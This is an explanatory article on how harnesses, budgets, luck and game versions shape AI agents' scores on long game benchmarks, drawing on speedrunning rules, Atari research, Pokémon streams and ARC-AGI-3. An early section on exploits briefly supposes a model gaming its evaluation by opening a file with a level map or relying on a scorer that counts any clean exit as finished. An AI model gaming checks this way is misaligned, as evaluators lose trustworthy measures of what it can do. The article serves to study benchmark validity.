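# Harnesses, exploits and fair comparison in long game benchmarks for AI agents, with lessons from speedrunning

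## What a game benchmark for agents measures

In a game benchmark, an AI system plays a video game and researchers score how far or how quickly it progresses. Companies and universities use these benchmarks, along with sets of exam questions, to compare AI models. Unlike answers in an exam, actions in a game affect what the player faces next, so a mistake in the first hour can still hinder the player in the tenth.

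In the simplest setup, a program sends a model a screenshot of the game showing a corridor with a door at the far right. The model replies "right". The program presses the right button and sends a new screenshot, and this repeats until the character walks through the door or the program stops the game.

The *model* here is the trained AI system by itself. The *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its actions. Some harnesses also keep the model's notes and offer it tools, such as a place to run code. An *agent* is a model and harness working together. A *run* is one recorded attempt, from a defined start to a defined end. The *budget* is the limit on what a run may use, whether in actions, money, hours or tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

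An *exploit* is any use of an unintended route to a better result. A *glitch* is behaviour in the game that its makers did not intend and a player can trigger. For example, a collision error might let the character slip through the corridor wall, and using that glitch to reach the door sooner is an exploit inside the game. A model could also exploit the harness, for example by opening a file that contains a map of the level, or the scoring, if the scoring program counts every game that closes without an error as finished.

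Published benchmarks resemble the corridor example. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 text games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Its basic harness sends the model a task description and the opening state. The model then submits exactly one legal action, the game applies it, the harness adds the new state to the conversation, and the cycle repeats. Even with a harness this simple, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together, which is how Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it.

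### Why researchers use long games

Researchers use games as benchmarks for mostly practical reasons. A game is a simulation that costs little to run and that other researchers can rerun. It has a clear end, so nobody has to judge whether the player finished, and popular games have decades of recorded times for comparison. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores agents on how fast they finish, gives much the same list. Its results also show that times can separate agents that a pass-or-fail test would score the same. Three models playing Pokémon Blue from screenshots all reached the first gym badge, but they took 160,021, 283,474 and 477,140 frames, against a human record of about 40,435.

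*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) argued for using games made by an independent party, so that experimenters could not shape the test to suit their own method. Newer benchmarks have largely given up that advantage because the solutions and routes of famous games are probably in the model's training data, a problem called *contamination*. Battleday and colleagues therefore wrote their own games and keep 49 of the 70 private.

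Researchers hope to learn about much more than the game itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives agents a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and no instructions. It is designed to test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the environment behaves, working out the goal without being told, and planning and carrying out a route to it.

Winning a game does not by itself show that an agent has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines task validity as the requirement that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. In one customer-service benchmark, the paper reports, an agent that returned empty responses succeeded 38% of the time, because some requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as the right answer.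 Games have the same weakness. In the Atari version of Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best of their early players took no action, since a player who refuses to play never loses a point.

DiG-bench has better evidence than most benchmarks about what it measures. Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules, with no hints on strategy, and its wins rose from 18 to 69 out of 70 games. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies in discovering the rules, as intended, and that reading the screen and planning moves contribute little. But the evidence comes from one model, and a weaker planner might have kept losing even after being told the rules.

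### The score and its inputs

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. For a long game it makes sense to write out four more inputs:

score = f(model, harness, game version, rules, budget, luck)

The harness's effect on a score is easy to overlook, even when the harness is minimal. GPT-5.5 can take in a million tokens of text at once (its context), but the cloud service used in the DiG-bench tests limited it to 272,000. In very long games, the harness therefore had to drop the oldest steps from the history. A reader of the results table would naturally attribute any resulting losses to the model.

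The game version covers the release, the machine or emulator (software that imitates an old console) and the starting conditions. The rules define what counts as finishing and what the scorer counts along the way. ARC-AGI-3 counts only turns that affect the game, not reasoning, tool calls or internal retries, so a move counts as one action whether the agent makes it at once or after an hour of deliberation. DiG-bench does not score the number of steps, to avoid penalising experiments.

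An agent's score can depend mostly on how many attempts it is allowed. In one part of SpeedrunBench, the agent edits a list of button presses, one for each frame, and submits it for replay 200 times instead of playing live. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started from a 9,498-frame solution to a level of the platform game SuperTux and shortened it to 9,428. Fujinuma and colleagues then let the same model try out up to 200 candidate lists before each submission and changed nothing else. It finished at 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record.

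Luck also affects the score. A model given the same screen twice may answer differently, and in a long game one early difference can make two runs diverge. Repeated runs would show how large this effect is, but they are expensive. Battleday and colleagues ran most pairings of model and game once.

If one agent beats another, the gap is evidence about the two models only if the other five inputs were equal or somebody has measured how much they contribute. Published figures often meet neither condition. Frontier systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and a few months later Battleday and colleagues cited 95.5% for a product called Prime Agent. Both the model and the harness had changed between those figures, and the 95.5% covers only the public games.

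Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for a fair comparison. The first runs every model in the same disclosed harness. This gives a clean ranking, but one specific to that harness, because a harness that makes the model check its own work will help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. The second tests every combination of several models and several harnesses. They did this for coding, with three closely matched models and three harnesses, and each combination attempted 100 tasks twice. Comparing each pair of models across each pair of harnesses gives nine comparisons, and in six of them changing the harness reversed the order of the models. Three of those reversals involve a gap of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts, so luck could account for them. The other three involve only gaps of two points or more. These numbers are still small and come from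 coding, but they suggest that a ranking of similar models in one harness may not hold in another.

A shared harness can also do too much of the task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a setting in which the harness performs every critical step and the model only fills in templates, so the models tie however much they differ. A harness that computed the path to the door and left the model only to confirm it would have this effect on the corridor game.

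Each of the 70 DiG-bench games was beaten by at least one person on a first attempt. Because this result pools many players, it is better compared with the models' pooled result than with any single model's score. Between them, the eight models beat 57 games in the basic harness, while the best single model, Claude Opus 5, beat 50.

### Speedrunning

Speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, have been working on this problem for about thirty years. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) traces speedrunning to the 1990s, when the shooter Doom let players save a performance as a small file of inputs that others could watch inside the game. The most popular site, speedrun.com, now hosts more than 5.4 million runs. Two times are comparable only if both players attempted the same thing, so each game's community defines *categories*, which are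 named sets of rules, and ranks runs within each one. In "Any%", players only have to reach the end, by any means. In "100%", they usually have to complete most of the optional objectives as well. Super Mario 64 has separate categories for collecting 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars, and some games have categories that forbid particular glitches, such as leaving the bounds of the level.

A person plays a *real-time run* live from start to finish. A *tool-assisted speedrun*, or TAS, is a list of inputs that its author builds frame by frame and then plays back. TASVideos, a site for these runs, describes a TAS as an input file that should play back exactly the same way every time. The author works in an emulator that can pause the game and return to a *saved state*, a stored copy of the whole game, so they can retry a missed jump. According to *The Gold Split #18*, an explainer on speedrun.com, the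 work takes weeks, months or even years. Real-time runs submitted to speedrun.com join a queue, and the game's moderators watch each run and verify or reject it, according to the site's guide, *Submitting a Speedrun*. The moderators are volunteers who use the site. Under its *Moderation Rules*, they should have the backing of the game's players, though they may generally verify their own runs.

The distinction between live and tool-assisted play already matters for AI results. An agent that edits a list of button presses and replays it 200 times is working like someone making a tool-assisted speedrun. Fujinuma and colleagues compare such agents with real-time human records, but a speedrunner would put the two in different categories and expect the tool-assisted time to be faster.

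### The Atari precedent

AI researchers had a similar problem with the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare and colleagues released for games from the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. The platform sends a program the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and accepts one of 18 joystick actions in return. Hundreds of papers used it, and over the years they increasingly used different settings. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the differences and proposed a common set of rules.

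Some researchers ended a training game when the game was over, others as soon as the player lost a life. Some measured practice in games played and others in frames. Since good players survive longer in many games, counting games gave quick learners extra practice. Some reported the average score after training, while others reported the score of the best version of the program from any point in training, which inflates the score of an unstable learner. Each choice was defensible, but papers compared scores produced under different choices, partly because re-running older methods under matching settings took so much computing. The revised rules end a game only at "game over", count practice in frames and report average scores during learning.

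The most interesting change dealt with memorisation. Atari games on the platform always started in the same state, and the same inputs always led to the same outcome, so a program could score well by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which remembers every sequence it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally deviating at random to look for a better one. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, about twice the 3,501 of DQN, a well-known learning program of the time.

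Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At each time step, the platform repeats the previously executed action with probability 0.25 and otherwise executes the player's new one. The disturbance is slight, with an average delay of a third of a step. A player who watches the screen can correct for it, but a memorised sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game. The Brute's average on Asterix dropped to 308, while DQN's slipped to 3,123. Across the five games tested, DQN's score never changed by more than 11%, but a third program, which also learned from the screen, lost up to a fifth of its score.

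Sticky actions would break any tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), because its input file depends on identical playback. Speedrunners allow memorised sequences but rank them separately, while Machado and colleagues changed the game so that memorising no longer helped. Either policy gives a fair comparison if everyone being compared has played under it.

To judge a claim that one agent outplayed another, or outplayed a person, a reader therefore needs to know what help the player got, which tricks the rules allowed, how many tries and how much time and money went into the result, and what evidence shows that the run happened as described.

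## What a harness supplies: screens, controls, memory and hints

Most of the help an agent gets in a long game comes from its harness, and Pokémon harnesses have the fullest public record. In Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical Game Boy games, the player guides a character through towns, caves and mazes, trains a team of creatures, wins eight gym badges and finally beats a group of opponents called the Elite Four. The game pauses in battle until the player enters a command, so a model loses little by thinking slowly. Models have had far more trouble finding their way around.

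Two live streams made Pokémon a public test of AI models in 2025. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, runs Claude Plays Pokémon. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, runs Gemini Plays Pokémon. Their harnesses and most later ones have the same kinds of parts. Each part makes up for something the models do poorly, so the run no longer tests their ability to do it.

### What the model sees

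The simplest harness sends the model an unaltered screenshot. In spring 2025, models could do little with it. *Research Notes* (2025) is a hobbyist's account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, starting from a basic harness provided by Hershey. In the first room, the models usually headed for a bed or a plant, confidently stated that it was the stairs, and wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real staircase by chance.

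The hobbyist therefore made the harness print coordinates on the screenshot's tiles and mark impassable tiles red, passable ones cyan and other characters maroon. With these labels, a model no longer has to tell a wall from a path by looking, so the run no longer tests that ability. The labels did not completely solve the problem, as the models still tried to walk through red squares.

Harnesses can also read values from the console's memory and pass them to the model as text. In the hobbyist's harness, one such tag gave the player's location. Without it, models made up a location and acted on it. Even with it, they treated the tag as wrong until the prompt stated that it came straight from the game's memory and had to be trusted. The tag compensates for the models' poor grasp of their situation, and it also removes the task of working out the location from the surroundings.

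Zhang's harness went further and turned most of the screen into text. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, explains that Gemini struggled to use the Game Boy's raw pixels. For part of the game Zhang removed the images, and the agent played roughly as well as before. This is fairly good evidence that his stream did not test vision, although the comparison covers only part of one run.

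Descriptions such as "plays from the screen" are a poor guide to what a model receives. Hu (2026) examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* and found just one that gave the model only screenshots. In another, the screenshot never reached the model.

### What the model can do

The simplest control tool lets the model press one button or a short sequence of them, so crossing a town can take dozens of decisions. Hershey's harness adds a navigator that walks the character to a tile the model names on the screen. According to *Research Notes*, none of the three models could manage a route more complicated than a straight line, and the navigator hid much of this weakness from people watching the stream. Claude could not tell which tile was which, so it used the navigator badly until the harness printed coordinates on the screenshot.

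The navigator reaches only visible tiles, so the model still needs a rough idea of where it is going. A path-finder that works across a whole map removes much of that need. Zhang's path-finder was a second instance of Gemini with its own prompt, rather than the ordinary code most software uses. It worked out routes by reasoning alone, for example by simulating breadth-first search, which checks tiles in order of their distance from the start. It found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. Gemini was therefore still finding the routes, while the harness supplied reliable map data, a suggested method and a prompt devoted to that task.

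Some newer harnesses let the model write and run code. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize did this when it tested the model with custom tools. With such a harness, a model can write its own path-finder. Whether that counts as help is debatable, since the model does the work, but the run tests programming more than step-by-step navigation.

### What the model remembers

A model's only record of the game is what its context contains. An outside description of Hershey's harness, *Claude Plays Pokemon*, explains that a playthrough far exceeds the 200,000 tokens Claude could then take in, so the harness replaced older conversation with summaries. Zhang's harness did the same roughly every 100 actions, according to his page about the stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). A larger context might not have helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro could accept more than a million tokens, but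 as its context grew well past 100,000, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.

Summaries lose detail, so many harnesses also let the model keep notes, but a bad note can do lasting damage. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reported that Claude once deleted all its notes on a cave called Mt. Moon after wrongly concluding that it had got through. In an early run of Hu's harness, a small model wrote that movement failed in every direction. It relied on that note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run.

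Notes are a better test than most other aids because the model still has to decide what to write down. In an example from Anthropic that Hu cites, Sonnet 3.5 had accumulated 31 files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. At the same step count, Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and ten files in organised directories, including a list of lessons from its own failures. A map that the harness fills in automatically would have hidden part of this difference, because it records where the player has been whether or not the model does.

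### Helpers, hints and the operator

Both 2025 streams used a second copy of the model as a critic. Zhang's, called Guidance Gemini, reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. *Research Notes* describes a hobbyist's harness that also had a critic, and reports that the critic helped more than it hurt, mainly by breaking the model out of pointless loops, though it sometimes adopted a false belief from the main conversation and repeated it. Noticing that a plan has failed is an important ability in a long game, and a scheduled critic does much of that noticing for the model.

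Hints can be as short as a phrase in the prompt. *Research Notes* describes how Claude searched a forest maze better after the prompt recommended a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before trying another. Claude still gave up just short of the exit. Gemini had a helper for the puzzles in Victory Road, a late cave in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. The helper's prompt explained how the boulders behave and what a solution should look like, according to the appendix of Google's report, which *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints. The model still had to find the solution, but somebody else had identified the problem and stated its rules.

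Zhang chose not to supply an outside walkthrough, to keep the run fair. Guidance Gemini still produced a "Walkthrough" from its training data, though it was often wrong or incomplete. Withholding a guide does not remove one that the model has already learned.

The operator is also part of the set-up. A person who watches an agent get stuck, works out why and adds a tool has diagnosed the problem for the agent, even if the tool contains no information about the game.

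### Claude and Gemini in spring 2025

By April 2025 Gemini was nearly twice as far through Pokémon as Claude and had used about a third as many actions. Bradshaw (2025) compared the two set-ups in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* and concluded that these results could not show whether Gemini was the better player.

| | Claude Plays Pokémon | Gemini Plays Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Pokémon Red | Pokémon Blue |
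| Screen | Screenshot with a coordinate grid | Screenshot with a grid and more detailed text labels |
| Map | No minimap | Text minimap that fills in as the player explores |
| Travel | Navigator to any suitable tile on the screen | Buttons, or a second Gemini that plans a longer route |
| Actions by 19 April 2025 | About 215,000 | About 68,000, with roughly the first 48 hours uncounted |

The action counts exaggerate Gemini's lead in efficiency. Claude had picked up its latest important item at about 118,000 actions, almost three weeks earlier. It took the other 97,000 actions while stuck, so the ratio between the two counts grew every day that Hershey left the stream on.

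Claude 3.7 may have been held back because it could not tell a tree that the player has to cut down from the ordinary ones. *Research Notes* suggests that this may be the only reason Gemini had got further, though at that point nobody had tested whether Gemini could see the difference. A retrospective from the following year, *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), attributes much of Gemini's lead to having learned in training that the way out of Cerulean City was a tree on the city's east side. Neither explanation has much to do with planning or reasoning.

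Zhang also changed his harness during the run. On 14 April he added the path-finder, which Gemini used to solve a maze in the Rocket Hideout where it had been stuck. He edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes between floors, because its plans had begun to include things that did not exist. Later he added the helper for boulder puzzles, for use in Victory Road.

On his page about the stream, Zhang rejects the charge of cheating. He writes that his interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and never gave specific hints, with one exception. He told Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, which the original game requires because of a bug. Bradshaw describes at least one more specific hint. While Gemini was lost in the Rocket Hideout, Zhang told it to stay on floor B3F and solve the maze there. Gemini left the floor anyway, so the hint may not have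 helped, but the episode shows how hard it is to reconstruct an operator's help from memory.

Gemini finished the game on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. Zhang then stopped changing the harness and started a new run, which Gemini finished in 406.5 hours. The second run is much better evidence that the agent could play unaided, because Zhang had promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system blocked it completely, and to restart from the beginning if he did. But the halved time cannot be attributed to the harness alone, because the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a new prompt. The prompt told the model to act as if it had never played before, which may have reduced its false beliefs.

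The fixed harness was not neutral either, because Zhang had developed it on the same game and added tools for the obstacles where Gemini had got stuck. Success in the second run therefore does not show how the agent would do in a game nobody had prepared it for.

Zhang asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark. He thought Claude's framework had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. He defended the minimap by saying that people build mental maps as they play and current models could not. Bradshaw argued that Pokémon is a good test of a model only if the model manages mostly without specialised tools. Both positions are reasonable. An engineer who wants a working agent should give it a map, but a researcher comparing models learns more without one.

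### Later completions

OpenAI's models also finished Pokémon Red in 2025. GPT-5 took 6,470 steps and o3 took 18,184, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. GPT-5 had a minimap as well as screenshots, according to MeinMMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week*, published during the run. GPT-5.1 then completed the longer Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, about three times as long as a human player needs.

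*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025), which reports the Crystal run, calls its harness "fairly minimal". The harness included a minimap, a navigator that relied on the model's reasoning, and a tool for placing markers on the map. Its prompt also told the model to explore nearly everything first, so that the minimap would be complete before the model needed it. The post notes that this gets around many weaknesses in vision and spatial reasoning. Readers need a list of a harness's parts to understand what "minimal" means.

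Claude took another year to finish Red. Its harness gave it much less help than similar projects gave their models, which is why *Claude Plays Pokémon: Opus 4.5 Follow-up* considers the stream the best test of underlying progress in models. The step counts support this view to some extent. Judging by the figures in *A Year Late*, Opus 4.5 took about 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, including 112,000 in one mansion full of switches and barriers. Opus 4.6 got there in about 30,000, but was then stuck there for months because it could not reliably recognise the switches that the boulders had to cover.

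Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Hershey had given it tools for zooming in on parts of the screen and for storing screenshots. He had also removed help over the preceding versions, including the critic, some hints about the graphics and much of the general advice in the prompt. *A Year Late* credits the win mainly to better vision, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in.

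This explanation is plausible, but other things had changed too. The new harness let the model press more buttons in one turn, and one viewer thought this mattered more than the zoom tool because Claude could run from random battles in fewer steps. Claude was also lucky to have thrown away, early on, an item that teaches a creature to dig out of caves. Earlier versions had used that ability to escape when they got confused, losing their progress each time. Nobody ran the older models in the new harness, so it is unknown how much the model, the harness and luck each contributed.

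About two months before Claude's victory, Gemini won Pokémon Blue again, this time without the minimap, the ready-made path-finding and boulder helpers, or the precomputed list of passable tiles. It could still write Python scripts to find routes. According to *A Year Late*, this harness was comparable to Claude's. The progress since 2025 is therefore real, because models from two companies now finish the game with much less assistance than the first winner had.

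### Screenshots alone, and a list of choices

In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, playing from raw screenshots with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. Hu found that the company had not published the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts, so Hu built a harness to match the description and let Fable 5 play for 2,000 turns.

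Each turn, the model received one enlarged screenshot and its own notes. It had one tool for pressing buttons and another for rewriting the notes, and every 20 turns it summarised the conversation so far. The harness had no critic or map, and the model couldn't return to saved states. The game kept running while the model generated its response, and the game's text was all in Chinese because Hu's copy was a fan translation. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

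Even this harness helped slightly. It waited for the picture to stop moving before it took a screenshot, and the prompt warned that introductory films repeat until the player presses a button. The run is still convincing evidence that Fable 5 could read the screen and control the game without the labels that earlier models needed. It is much weaker evidence that the model could finish the game with the same harness, although Hu calls finishing a question of budget. The first badge is one of eight, and the places where earlier models lost weeks all come after it.

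Hu read the model's reasoning and found that it was using information that had not appeared on the screen. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city, but the game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. The prompt had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games.

Hu then tried the same model and harness on a Chinese copy of Pokémon Crystal, which the model seemed to remember in less detail. In 763 turns, with three starts from the beginning, the model never got past Route 29, an early road. Hu attributes the difference to memory, not vision. The notes about the parcel are strong evidence that memory helped in FireRed, but the Crystal comparison adds less than Hu suggests, because Crystal runs on an older console with a coarser picture and Route 29 may be harder to cross from screenshots. Hu's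 proposed next test, a version of the game with an altered map, is better because remembered routes would mislead the model.

Jev, a decision model rather than a language model, is close to the opposite extreme. Its developer says it finished Pokémon Red in under a week by choosing from lists of options that its harness had prepared. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Claude Opus 5 also coached Jev when it got stuck.

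Jev's win in under a week, after language models had stalled in the game for months, is not necessarily a large advance, because Jev had less to do. Fable 5 had to interpret every picture, find its own way and choose each button, while Jev only had to pick from a list of options. The win doesn't show that Jev could have drawn up that list or played with the buttons alone. A useful control would be to replace Jev with a very simple chooser, such as one that picks at random or always takes the first option. If that chooser also finished the game, most of the credit would belong to the harness and the coach.

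### GPT-6 Astra in Portal and Minecraft

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents Astra as the world's best model at general computer use, and people soon tried it on games outside the Pokémon series. In September 2026 an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had it play Portal, a first-person puzzle game in which the player crosses rooms by placing linked openings on walls, floors and ceilings. Astra finished the game, and according to Jin's *GPT-6 Astra прошла Portal без человека* (2026), no human took part in the play.

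The harness supplied screenshots, the character's position and a set of control tools. It also froze the game while Astra was thinking, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Astra sent a sequence of inputs, and the game resumed to carry them out, then stopped again. The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls. It would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's list prices, but CozyBlaze paid for it through a $200 subscription.

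With the pauses cut out, the video lasts about two hours, so the game was paused for roughly 22 of the 24 hours. Pausing makes up for Astra's slow thinking, but it also means the run doesn't test quick reactions. To freeze the game, CozyBlaze modified SourcePauseTool, a program that speedrunners use to build tool-assisted runs of Portal and related games. Speedrunners would not rank the resulting run alongside real-time runs. The position data also makes it easier for Astra to locate itself in three dimensions.

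Portal came out in 2007, and solutions to all its rooms are easy to find online, so Astra may have known them, as Fable 5 knew about the parcel. Notebookcheck's description of the game as an unfamiliar environment for the model is therefore doubtful. CozyBlaze makes no large claims for the run and declines to call it a benchmark. The run does show that a general-purpose model can carry out a long series of spatial plans in a three-dimensional game, as long as the game waits for the model.

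Astra's results were more mixed in Minecraft, an open-ended game about gathering materials and building. The testing company Vals AI ran Astra for 141 hours, and Astra got further than any previous AI system in that test. It then put its most valuable equipment in a chest. An exploding monster called a creeper destroyed the chest and the bed that marked where the character would return after dying. Astra later spent several hours only farming potatoes.

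Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* compares the farming to a human loss of motivation. A fault in the agent's memory could produce the same behavior. If a summary kept the immediate need for food but dropped the long-term goal, the agent would keep farming for as long as it followed that summary. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the notes and summaries Astra was using during those hours.

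## How far the harness moves the score

In the Pokémon streams, the model and the harness usually changed together. To measure the harness's effect, researchers keep the model fixed, change the harness and repeat the same tasks. The results range from no measurable difference to a gap of 80 percentage points. The biggest gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, and they led OpenAI to dispute its models' official scores there.

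### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is a series of levels played without instructions. Depending on the game, the player can press direction keys, click on a cell, undo a move or use an input whose effect varies by game.

In FT09, a game described in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), small patterned tiles specify which of their neighbours should match a reference colour and which should differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. A player who remembers the basic rule only has to learn the new controls instead of starting again.

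The score gives credit for completed levels, with less credit when the player uses more actions than people did. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline. The scores below come from two sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public games, and developers can tune a harness on them. The official leaderboard uses semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

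### GPT-5.6 Sol's lost reasoning

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness.

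After each action, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the reasoning behind them. In a game like FT09, it could work out what a patterned tile meant, click once, and then have to work it out again.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold about 40 grids at most. In a longer game, this removed Sol's early experiments from the conversation.

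OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning between actions and to replace the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

This is strong evidence that the harness had held Sol back. The model and the games stayed the same, and Sol used fewer tokens, which rules out the explanation that it did better because it was allowed to think more. But OpenAI gives a score only for both settings together, so we don't know how much each contributed. It also set the new limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, which it considers nearly equivalent because each character in the grids takes about one token.

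OpenAI's explanation is that it keeps its models' earlier reasoning available to them, both in training and in its own products. If so, Sol's training had not prepared it for the official harness. ARC Prize had chosen the same plain interface for every model so that it could compare models from different companies.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction, much like OpenAI's test of Sol. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

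| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

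The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. Effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the game again each time, and more thinking helps it do that, while a model that keeps its reasoning can work it out once.

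This doesn't explain why Astra scored twice as much with no reasoning as with low reasoning in the Standard harness. Perhaps, without private reasoning, it reasoned more in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. Comparing the notes from the two runs could test this.

The higher scores also cost less to achieve at every effort level. ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, this time including the public games. In those 167 cases, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

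### Claude Opus 5 and the public games

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the official leaderboard in August 2026 with 30.2%. A developer, Jeremy Berman, then gave it a computer. His harness consisted of Claude Code (Anthropic's harness for programming), one command for acting in the game and a log of everything that had happened so far. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) that Opus 5, with no internet access, scored 96.2% on the 25 public games and finished 24 of them, for a total of $540. With two attempts at each game, it scored 99.3%.

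Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, about 12,700 lines in all, although Berman's prompt did not tell it to write any. It wrote code to interpret the grid in every game and code to search for solutions in 23 of them. It built a working simulator for nine games. A simulator is particularly useful on this benchmark because the model can try moves in it without using actions that count towards the score.

Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official leaderboard and 96.2% on the public games when it could use a computer. 凤凰网 attributes the whole 66-point jump to computer use, which overstates the effect because the task set changed too. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games seem to be easier, but a difference of that size could account for only part of Opus 5's improvement.

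Lehmann and Vahdati cite scores of 100% on the public games with Opus 5 for three other harnesses: Nvidia's AVO system and two research harnesses, VISTA and Tycho. GPT-5.6 Sol has been tested with the widest range of harnesses on the same 25 games, so its results best show how far a harness can move one model's score.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
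| Official harness | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Berman's set-up, with OpenAI's Codex in place of Claude Code | 73.7% | 凤凰网 |
| Retrodict | 99.86% | Lehmann and Vahdati |
| Tycho | 100% | Lehmann and Vahdati |

The scores near 100% are weaker evidence of performance on unfamiliar games, because people steered the development of these harnesses and Tycho's developers used the full public set to choose between versions.

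### How a mixed comparison misleads

After Astra's release, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92.1 points. Both scores come from the semi-private games, but Astra used the Provider Adapter and Sol used the Standard harness. Constantin (2026) points this out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* and adds that her own publication, The Next Web, had printed the comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, and the gap is 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points come from changing Astra's harness.

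The headline of Constantin's article goes too far in the other direction. Astra needed the better harness to reach 99.9%, but Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it the same kind of harness, with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score was also on the public games, where it does better, so Astra is probably at least 60 points ahead when both models keep their reasoning.

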